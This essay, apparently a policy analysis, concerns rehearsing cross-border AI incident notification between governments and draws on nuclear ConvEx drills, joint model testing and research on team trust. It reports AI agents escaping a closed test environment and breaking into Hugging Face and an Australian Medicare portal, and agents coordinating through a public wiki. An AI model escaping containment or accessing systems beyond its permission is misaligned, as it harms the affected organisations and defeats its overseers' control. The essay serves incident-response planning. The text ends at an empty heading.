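# Pilot exercises for AI incident response between governments: what they can establish before a real crisis

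## AI incidents that cross borders, and the kinds of exercise governments can run

A pilot exercise is a small first rehearsal that tests whether a procedure works before governments adopt or expand it. Here, the procedure is how one government warns another that an AI system has done serious harm or may soon do so. Two kinds of exercise suit a first attempt. In a notification drill, one government sends another a practice alert and records whether, how quickly and how correctly the other responds. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis step by step without deploying staff or equipment. Nuclear regulators and cyber agencies have run both for many years. Governments have much less experience with such exercises for AI, but since the summer of 2026 they have had real incidents on which to base them.

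### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human oversight) escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they reached parts of its production systems and copied four private code repositories. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which draws on published investigations, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in.

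Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not identify its source. It had already contacted law enforcement when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters that the FBI knew about the hack before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI said the story contained inaccuracies without specifying them, but the dates in its technical report fit that order. OpenAI saw suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face and told the company on 20 July, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. So the first government body known to have heard of the incident was a law enforcement agency, which learned of it from a victim that could not identify the source.

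Public accounts do not show when or how OpenAI itself first told the US government. OpenAI's account of the first response names outside advisers and affected companies but no government. In late July, European officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed the European Commission bilaterally before the news broke, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said the same of Anthropic, another American developer, whose models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. The officials did not say when or how the companies had informed the Commission.

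The second incident clearly crossed a border. On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It obtained non-public files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence up to 19 September from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released. The last two dates below come from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

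| Date (2026) | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past test runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a mailbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
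| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as low, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber and signals intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | 95 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
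| 24 September | 97 | Albanese announces the breach |

For the first 54 of those 97 days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. For the next 29, it knew but did not tell Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The last 14 days passed inside the Australian government. A drill between governments could have helped only with those 14 days and any time then needed to warn a second country. No foreign government appears in the correspondence up to 19 September, as Information Age presents it.

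The Australian case also shows how unreliable a first account can be. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its later public statement, as summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. On the day of the announcement, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's statement was less definite about one of the three, a Victorian health reporting system, where the company could not say how much of the information its agents should have been able to reach. KBIA also reported Albanese as placing the breach on 18 July, a month too late. An alert procedure that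 did not allow for corrections would have served Australia badly, and a drill that ends when the first message arrives would not reveal the problem.

### Why governments usually hear from the company

In both incidents, the developer held the records that could explain what had happened. Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own systems but could not attribute it until the two companies compared their findings. Australia's security agencies did not detect the Medicare breach, and the government has asked an inquiry to find out why. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing of 22 September. The Medicare agent, like most of the activity at Hugging Face, ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, which added to the difficulty because such a model has no outside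 users to report problems.

The law in most places also leaves the decision to the company. AI companies in Australia, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can currently choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The Australian cabinet has accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and it plans legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents.

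The European Union already has such a duty under its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Reporting so far has been patchy. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German programming wiki as a noticeboard. The Commission confirmed in September that it had OpenAI's incident report but would not say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The public learned of the episode from Reuters, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards (Fortune, 2026). In the "RubyGems" incident, the Commission knew what had happened and was in touch with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF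 : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The company is usually the source, but in the Hugging Face case the victim went to law enforcement, and outside researchers and journalists exposed the wiki. A scenario writer can reasonably start from any of these sources.

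Experts disagree about whether governments should fix domestic incident reporting before they practise notifying each other. The United States and China agreed after a summit in September to set up an incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would need a domestic system requiring companies to report incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Karson and Koh accept that poor visibility into domestic incidents could cause confusion, but they would start anyway because a channel takes time to build and the risks are growing quickly.

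The second view seems right for a pilot exercise. The organisers can write the company's report themselves and give it to the first government as the opening inject (new information that forces players to decide something). That lets them test the link between governments while the link to the company is still weak. The drawback is that the exercise doesn't measure the time before the alert reaches the right office. In Australia, that would have left out the first 83 days and much of the following nine.

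### What counts as an AI incident

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, because those need sustained repair rather than an emergency response. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. This definition covers much smaller events because it doesn't require urgency, but it excludes threats that have not yet had consequences,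 which Karson and Koh include.

Whether the Medicare breach counts as an AI incident depends on the definition. Marles called its impact relatively minor, and nobody needed a large-scale response, so it probably falls outside the IAPS definition. It still led to a telephone call between a prime minister and a chief executive, a government taskforce and plans for a new law. For exercises, it makes sense to keep most of the IAPS wording but relax the test of scale, defining an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. The Medicare breach is borderline even under this definition, which makes it useful for practice because players have to decide whether to send an alert at all. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called for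 standardised definitions at a summit in New Delhi in February, as Business Standard (2026) reported. Two governments running a pilot cannot wait for a world standard, so they need to agree on a shared definition themselves.

Governments also need to agree which activity they are practising. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished three that people often confuse. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge in all directions, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal message to a designated authority within a set time after a qualifying event, and it normally goes only from industry to government. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and it happens in real time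 among those involved.

Karson and Koh adopt this scheme but replace the Forum's term "reporting" with "incident notification", because "reporting" suggests a regulator and their proposed channel would be voluntary. "Notification" is also the better word between governments, since neither regulates the other. In the Australian case, OpenAI's email was notification, taking the portal offline was response, and OpenAI's later offer to help Australia work out better disclosure practices was information sharing. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The warning also applies to exercises, because a government can answer a practice alert within ten minutes and still have nobody able to analyse a real one.

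### The ladder of exercises

Emergency planners classify exercises by how much of a real response they involve. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency separates discussion exercises from those in which people carry out their actual tasks. The table below adapts that scheme to AI incidents and adds a contact check as the simplest exercise. The resource estimates are rough planning figures for two governments and are not based on a survey. Most of the time is spent on preparation.

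| Exercise | What happens | What it tests | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact check | One side calls or writes to the other's listed point of contact and asks for an acknowledgement | Whether the contact details are right and somebody answers, including at night | One or two people a side; under an hour |
| Notification drill | One side sends a practice alert about an invented incident; the other answers it and passes it on | The message format, the route inside the receiving government, speed and accuracy | Three to six people a side; a few weeks of part-time preparation, then some hours to a day |
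| Tabletop exercise | Officials discuss an unfolding scenario with a facilitator | Who decides what, on what information, and where plans conflict or run out | 10 to 30 people in all; two or three months of preparation, then half a day to a day |
| Functional exercise | Staff do their real jobs at their own desks, in real time, against simulated events | Whether teams can analyse, coordinate and keep up under pressure | 30 to 100 people; about six months of preparation, then one to three days |
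| Full-scale exercise | Agencies deploy real teams and equipment, and may shut down or isolate real or replica systems | Whether the whole response works in practice | Several hundred people; a year or more of preparation, then several days |

A more elaborate exercise does not necessarily test everything a simpler one does. Officials at a tabletop exercise can agree within a minute that they would "inform our partners" without finding out whether the partner's telephone number still works. A notification drill checks the number but reveals little about whether the people who receive the alert would make sensible decisions. The main reason to treat the two as a pair is that each tests something the other misses.

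The Australian timeline suggests what each exercise might have caught. OpenAI's email went from a company to an agency, but a message between governments can be delayed at the same points. A contact check would have shown that staff looked at the mailbox about once a day. A notification drill would also have tested the later steps, in which an agency rated the matter low and took five days to tell the Signals Directorate.

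A tabletop exercise is better suited to problems like the late involvement of the AI Safety Institute. On 19 September, an adviser in the minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because it had first worked on verifying and fixing the weakness. The adviser suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Nobody in that exchange had broken a rule, but the agency had treated the breach as an ordinary cyber incident. A facilitator can bring out such an assumption in an afternoon by asking "who else needs to know?"

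Only a functional exercise with realistic logs would test whether Australian specialists could have worked out the agent's behaviour without OpenAI's help, and that is too much for a pilot. A full-scale exercise is even further off. Until two governments have reliable contacts and an agreed message format, a large exercise would mostly find, at great expense, faults that a contact check finds in an hour.

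### How little governments have practised

The broadest recent survey of preparedness is the World Internet Conference report already mentioned, published in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The writing group assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The group also found especially clear gaps in emergency response, post-incident review, and cross-border information exchange and exercises.

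Governments often keep exercises confidential, and a method that relies on public information will miss those, so there may be more practice than these findings show. The findings may also overstate readiness, since the group looked for publicly verifiable arrangements, and a country can publish a procedure that nobody has ever tried. The group warns against reading the results as a ranking or extending them to countries outside the sample, and it left out military AI. The cutoff date also falls before Australia's announcement and the September summit. Still, I doubt a few unseen exercises would change the general picture, given how new most of the institutions are.

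## Deciding what a pilot should establish

A dozen people cannot test everything in one day, though organisers may want a first exercise to do so because governments have practised so little. The organisers therefore need to decide beforehand what they want to know by the end. A pilot might establish five things: that each side can reach the other, that both mean the same thing by key words, that a procedure works, that each side knows who can decide what, and that the people involved trust one another. Practice produces these in quite different ways. Trust needs the most care because a good exercise can strengthen some kinds of trust and barely affect others.

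### Contact, meaning, procedure and authority

Practice improves contact mainly by exposing faults that staff can then fix, such as a dead number or a mailbox that is read only once a day. For a test call to be informative, the caller has to use the route on the official list, at an hour the other side does not expect, and reach a duty officer who recognises the alert and knows where to send it. A call at an agreed time to the official who helped plan the exercise would establish almost nothing. The result becomes less reliable as people change jobs. Even when the line works, the other government may not answer, as has happened with hotlines between rival governments.

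Governments come to mean the same thing by a term by applying it to the same case, getting different results and finding out why. The best example so far is from autumn 2024, when the AI safety institutes (AISIs) of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, tested one model on the same set of school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and two had used identical ones. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per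 cent, against 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US.

So three friendly teams had measured slightly different things under one name, even though the test was public and had right and wrong answers. Words such as "contained", "compromised" and "serious" leave much more room for interpretation. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players without agreed escalation thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A pilot would have to show that both sides sort the same written cases in the same way. They would need to do this separately and before any discussion, because the less confident team might otherwise adopt the other's reading. The borderline Medicare breach could be one of those cases.

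Following a procedure literally shows where people get stuck. The duty officer may lack permission to forward the message, or the form may have no space for a correction. Practice improves the procedure only if somebody then changes the step and tests it again. The procedure works if people who did not write the rules can use it to get a message to someone who can act on it, and then send a correction along the same route. One successful run shows that this is possible but does not establish that it will usually happen.

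Knowing who can decide what depends on memory as much as on organisation charts. Psychologists call a group's shared system of remembering "transactive memory", in which each member holds part of the knowledge and knows who holds the rest. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang and colleagues (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, but only the people trained in groups kept the same partners. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Raters watched videotapes of such groups to see whether members specialised in different parts of the task, coordinated smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge of radios. A review by Lewis and Herndon (2011) found that laboratory and field studies had since consistently linked transactive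 memory with better group performance.

A joint exercise could work in the same way, since an official who has watched a foreign ministry wait for a regulator's approval will probably remember which of the two to call. The pilot would have to show that, some weeks after the exercise, each side can name the other's office that can demand a developer's logs, restrict a model or approve a public statement, and that the other side confirms the answer. These answers will be stable only if governments assign a lead institution in advance for each class of AI crisis, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

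In the radio experiment, the benefit went to people who worked again with the partners they had trained with. Governments rotate their staff, and a successor who inherits the contact list won't remember the exercise, so the after-action report has to record who turned out to hold which powers. Organisers should also ask existing contacts how they already divide the work. Wegner, studying couples, expected that an imposed scheme for dividing up what to remember might interfere with the one the partners had already developed.

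### Three kinds of trust

An official who says she trusts her counterparts abroad may mean that they are good at their jobs, that they tell her the truth, or that their government means hers no harm. Any one of these can easily be true without the others. An excellent analyst may slant a report under orders, and an honest one may work for a government that will exploit whatever it learns.

Exercises most directly affect trust in competence, because participants can watch each other work. A drill in which somebody acknowledges a message reveals little about competence, but a tabletop exercise reveals more if a specialist has to explain an ambiguous log to the other team. The aim should be for each team to judge the other's competence more accurately, not just more favorably. If a team badly misreads the log, its counterparts should leave with less confidence in that team.

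Trust in a colleague's honesty is harder to change. Players lose nothing by disclosing invented facts, so openness inside the scenario is weak evidence of openness in a crisis. Admitting real faults is stronger evidence, because a team that tells its partner that the duty officer missed the call, or that its translation reversed the meaning of a sentence, reveals something it could have hidden. The maths test gave Singapore's institute a chance to admit a fault, and the institute published both the old score and the new one. Organisers can create similar chances by asking both sides to write down their own mistakes and exchange the lists.

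An exercise can do very little about the other government's intentions. The UK and US institutes had been testing models together since 2024, but in September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Washington reversed the request within weeks. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said a summit with King Charles III had enabled the conversations that secured the change, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Good relations between specialists did not prevent the request or, in the public account, lead to its reversal.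 Since this happened between close allies, a pilot between rivals should not list trust between governments among its aims.

Research on temporary teams is relevant to the first two kinds of trust. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) used the term "swift trust" for what develops when people with no shared history have to rely on each other at once. Members of such groups use whatever information they have. They rely on roles, which make behaviour predictable, and often act as if trust already existed, which can help create it. Later writers added that this trust is endangered when people behave inconsistently in their roles or when roles blur.

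*How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021) tested seven possible sources of swift trust in a survey of 172 project managers. The composition of the team had the strongest effects. Reputation and institutional credentials had much weaker effects, and deliberate actions, such as seeking signs of trustworthiness or behaving as if trust existed, hardly mattered. Managers' reports about business projects may not apply to officials from two governments. Still, the result suggests that an organiser would do better to spend an hour choosing participants and clarifying their roles than running a trust-building activity.

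More trust is not always better, either. *Healthy Suspicion* (2019) reports an experiment that manipulated swift trust in 40 teams. Low-trust teams processed information more thoroughly and made better non-routine decisions, but did no better or worse on routine ones. AI incidents call for highly non-routine decisions, and first reports can be wrong, as OpenAI's was about credentials in the Medicare breach. A good pilot would therefore produce officials who answer each other's calls promptly and still ask how the caller knows what they are reporting.

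### The argument for starting before a crisis

The case for building these things early rests on five premises:

1. Some serious AI incidents leave only hours or days for a response.
2. The response will need information or action that another government controls.
3. Officials cannot build contacts, shared definitions and working trust in that time.
4. What they build beforehand will last until they need it.
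5. Building it costs little compared with the harm that it could prevent.

The time limit matters in some incidents but not all. The break-in at Hugging Face took only about three days. The Medicare breach had gone unrecorded for weeks, so a few extra hours spent looking for the right foreign official would have made no difference.

A government responding to an AI incident may need another government's help less than advocates of incident channels tend to assume. OpenAI briefed Australian officials itself, and when a company cooperates, a link between governments can look redundant. The link matters more when the company does not know what happened or will not say, or when its home government holds part of the evidence. That last situation may become more common, because President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models,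 according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If they do, the US government will hold reports that other governments need.

Officials can establish some things more quickly than others during a crisis. The work on swift trust suggests that strangers can cooperate quickly if their roles are clear, which counts against the third premise. Shared definitions seem to take longer to agree on. Even without an emergency, the three institutes met weekly during October and November 2024 to run a few public benchmarks and reconcile the results.

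Durability looks like the main weakness of pilots. Because people change jobs and institutions change their remits, a pilot that is never repeated may leave little behind after two years except an out-of-date contact list. The simplest exercises cost little, since they need few people and little time, and Mengesha and colleagues describe naming lead institutions and auditing existing trust networks as relatively budget-neutral. False confidence is a more serious concern than expense, because ministers can conclude from a successful pilot that they have solved a problem it barely addressed.

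Mengesha and colleagues also offer some direct evidence on what governments can improvise. They collected scenarios in four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats) and asked whether a generically competent government could field a given capability in time without special preparation. The answer was mostly no for 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated. International joint action ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule they tried. But the ratings were their own judgements, with at most two for each capability, and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. They treat the ranking as tentative. They also found that several capabilities were available without preparation in the biological and cyber scenarios, which is relevant here because both of the summer's incidents were break-ins.

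The same paper cites Chatham House, the London policy institute, for the observation that people built response networks during, not before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. If that is right, one could object that governments don't need pilot exercises because the necessary people will find each other when a crisis comes.

The original study, *Breaking the Deadlock on AI Governance* (March 2026), gives this reading little support. It says that crises accelerate the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". The 2008 crisis mainly empowered central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. The Financial Stability Board was new, but it succeeded an earlier forum. The study concludes that crisis governance works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

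WannaCry is a better case for improvisation, although the response drew on existing institutions and contacts, and the remedy was unusually simple. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and Chatham House describes the information-sharing that followed as relatively informal but agile and effective. The UK's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre was already there to coordinate the response, and the informal connections were between people already working in the field. Even so, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not come early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name, which didn't require another government to release logs or order a company to act.

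COVID-19 is the study's example of improvisation failing, but it also shows that having a channel is not enough. The World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a formal procedure for declaring an international emergency, yet neither produced a coordinated response among governments that disputed the origin of the disease and competed for vaccines.

Three cases, chosen to differ from one another, cannot settle how much preparation matters. Chatham House was also mainly studying when crises lead to lasting governance, rather than how fast responders can find each other. Its later statement that complete improvisation is "likely to be too protracted" for an AI crisis is a reasonable judgement, but it isn't based on measurement. The Option Space, which compares public health, nuclear and environmental cases, also concludes that international cooperation after a shock seems to depend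 on conditions already in place, though it notes that nobody agrees which precedents fit AI. Improvised networks are probably enough when the remedy is simple and the people who have it are free to act. For anything harder, the evidence favours having names, definitions and roles ready, but it does not show that exercises are the best way to prepare them.

### What joint model testing has built

Some of the necessary contacts already exist through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator and members shifted the emphasis towards the science of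 evaluation, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

The maths test described above was part of the Network's first joint exercise. The next two are described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

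| Joint test | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Ran Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model, on public tests of maths, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages |
| Published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined | Tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages |
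| Published July 2025 | Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK | Tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and fraud in nine languages, and for cyber capabilities |

Neither of the later lists of participants includes the United States, home of OpenAI, whose agents caused both of the summer's incidents.

The third test came closest to the work of an incident team. In the part on leaks and fraud, led by Singapore, the institutes used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. National teams translated the material and checked the verdicts of AI judges, which disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23 to 28 per cent of cases and were usually too lenient. In the cyber part, led by the UK, three members ran agents through hacking challenges, and staff from five institutes analysed the transcripts. Investigators of a rogue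 agent also have to read a long record of its actions and work out what it was trying to do. Specialists who have done this together know something about each other's competence and have learned not to rely on a model to read the record for them.

The participants in these tests have not practised incident response. Everyone knew the timetable and could examine the same models. No team withheld information that another urgently needed, and none had to wake a minister or decide whether to warn a foreign government on incomplete evidence. If two scores disagreed, the teams could wait for the next meeting. UK AISI states that the third test was intended mainly to understand problems of method, more than the results.

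The contacts may also be the wrong people for an emergency. According to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia drew on a university, the national science agency's data unit and three other outside organisations for the third test. Such experts may be the best people available to read an agent's logs, but they are unlikely to be on duty when an alert arrives at night or to have the authority to pass on its contents.

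At the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, members marked the completion of their first joint guidance, which is aimed at outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists more guidance, especially on testing agents, as the next step and gives the Network no role in incident response. Chatham House has proposed giving it one, with allied institutes forming rapid-response teams of technical experts under a wider mandate. This would build on working relationships among the members, but China is not a member.

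Members could run a smaller exercise without a new mandate. During the next joint test, one institute could contact another's duty office outside working hours with an invented report that the model under test had escaped its closed environment. The specialists would already know each other. The exercise would show whether the alert reached them and whether they knew whom they had to tell next in their own governments.

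## What nuclear notification drills and hotlines show

Nuclear authorities have been answering out-of-hours test alerts for more than twenty years. They work under a treaty that obliges states to warn each other, and an office in Vienna runs the tests. Real accidents during that time have shown some things that the drills could not.

### The duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation. On 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force that October and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations (OECD Nuclear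 Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) separates the warning from the explanation. If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border, the state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. This first message needs only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send fuller data, including the "assumed or established" cause, the expected course of the release and any protective measures. It has to send only what it knows at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops. This approach would suit AI incidents well, since a government could send a warning before anyone had worked out what an agent had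 done.

Each party must also name a point of contact that is always available, and must promptly report any change to the IAEA, which keeps the list. In practice, the agency distinguishes between a national warning point, which answers at any hour, and a national competent authority, which understands the message and can act on it. These may be different offices, so an alert can reach the warning point on time and still be held up before it reaches the competent authority.

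The treaty is vaguer about when the duty begins and how fast a state must act. The duty applies only if the release could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". National authorities acknowledged in the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001) that the state where the accident happened makes that judgement. Below that threshold, notification is voluntary. The treaty requires states to notify "forthwith" but sets no deadline. In 2005, nineteen years after Chernobyl, the authorities still had not agreed on one. When a working group proposed timelines, they did not accept its approach and asked for something more practical, "in line with actual capabilities", according to the IAEA's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005).

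### ConvEx, from a fax to a 36-hour exercise

The IAEA tests these arrangements through Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. The first tests whether contact points answer around the clock, and how quickly, according to the IAEA's *EPR exercises and training*. The second rehearses particular parts of the system, such as filling in reports or arranging assistance, and the third is a full-scale exercise. The IAEA's *Report of the Second Meeting* (2003) sets out the rules that national authorities approved that year. Those rules relied on fax machines and have since changed, but they show the reasoning well.

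| Exercise (2003 design) | Frequency and warning | What happens | Reply expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1a | Twice a year, unannounced | The IAEA faxes every warning point and competent authority | Warning point: 30 minutes. Authority: next working day, after logging in to the emergency website |
| ConvEx-1b | At a country's choice, up to once a quarter | A national contact point faxes the IAEA | By the next working day |
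| ConvEx-2a | Twice a year; authorities know only the month | The IAEA faxes the warning points, which must alert their competent authorities | Warning point: 30 minutes. Authority: 2 hours |
| ConvEx-2b | Once a year, announced | Authorities report on a developing scenario, using standard forms | 1 hour for each report |
| ConvEx-2c | Once a year, announced | Authorities follow a simulated emergency on the website | Confirmation that they have read and understood each message |
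| ConvEx-3 | Every four years, announced | States and international organisations test the whole exchange of information, usually around one country's national exercise | No fixed time |

ConvEx-2a is the most instructive exercise for AI because it times the handover between offices within a government. The competent authority had to report when the warning point had contacted it, so the IAEA could see which of the two offices had caused a delay. In the Medicare case, the longer delay came after staff had read the email, so a test that stopped at the first acknowledgement would have missed it.

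ConvEx-1b lets a country check that the International Atomic Energy Agency's office in Vienna is ready to respond, just as the agency checks on countries. Two governments without a central agency would need to be able to test each other even more.

Early tests and exercises found enough problems to justify the effort. At the 2001 meeting, the authorities expressed concern about how some contact points had performed in communication tests. They also found several errors in the contact list and noted that its details changed often. In a large exercise shortly before the meeting, with 55 states and 86 contact points, the IAEA's emergency centre sent about 20 messages, some of them with delays. At the 2003 meeting, delegates discussed duplicate faxes and confusion over Co-ordinated Universal Time, the shared standard for stating times across time zones. Some of these mundane faults would be hard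 to find without tests and exercises.

The 2003 meeting asked the IAEA to test contact points with low success rates more often, follow up with them and share the results with every competent authority. This seems a better use of effort than a fixed calendar that tests every office equally often, including those that always answer.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the system performs now. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists 13 ConvEx exercises between July 2024 and June 2025 and says that the agency evaluates its regular communication tests and shares the analysis, but it gives no response rates, response times or list of faults. The 30-minute and two-hour figures are therefore targets and do not show what nuclear contact points achieve.

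Prompt notification still appears to be difficult. The IAEA's *Report of the Eighth Meeting* (2016) records that delegates discussed language problems in urgent exchanges. After national authorities met in June 2024, the IAEA was still working with them to make sure that they informed it and the public promptly. At a conference in Riyadh in 2025, a speaker named better implementation of the notification and assistance conventions as one of three challenges for the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh*.

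Most of the recent exercises that the IAEA names were more specialised than the early tests. In four of the 13, held with South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia, participants practised assessing an accident and predicting its course. In another, participants from 28 countries rehearsed what to tell the public. The simple tests continue, and the IAEA says they serve partly to confirm the registered contact details.

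The latest full-scale exercise took place on 24 and 25 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations were due to take part, according to the IAEA (2025), and the NEA later counted 85 national and international organisations over 36 hours. Participants made decisions in real time about protecting the public, moving medical help across borders and informing the press. Field teams from eight countries practised measuring radiation in Romania. The United States sent one of those teams, and a Chinese medical emergency centre also took part, according to China CDC's *“ConvEx-3 (2025)” International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded*. Rivals can therefore take part in the same notification exercise, at least when the simulated accident is in a third country.

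Participation has been broad for some time. The 2017 exercise, hosted by Hungary, was to involve 82 states and 11 organisations, according to PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*, and the next took place in 2021 with the United Arab Emirates (WHO, 2025). But attendance is weak evidence of performance. On the day the Romanian exercise ended, the director of the IAEA's emergency centre said that it had "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation" (IAEA, 2025). He could hardly have known by then how many messages had arrived late or gone to the wrong office. The agency's annual report, dated a month later, did not list any faults either, perhaps because it was too soon.

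### Lines that carry something every day

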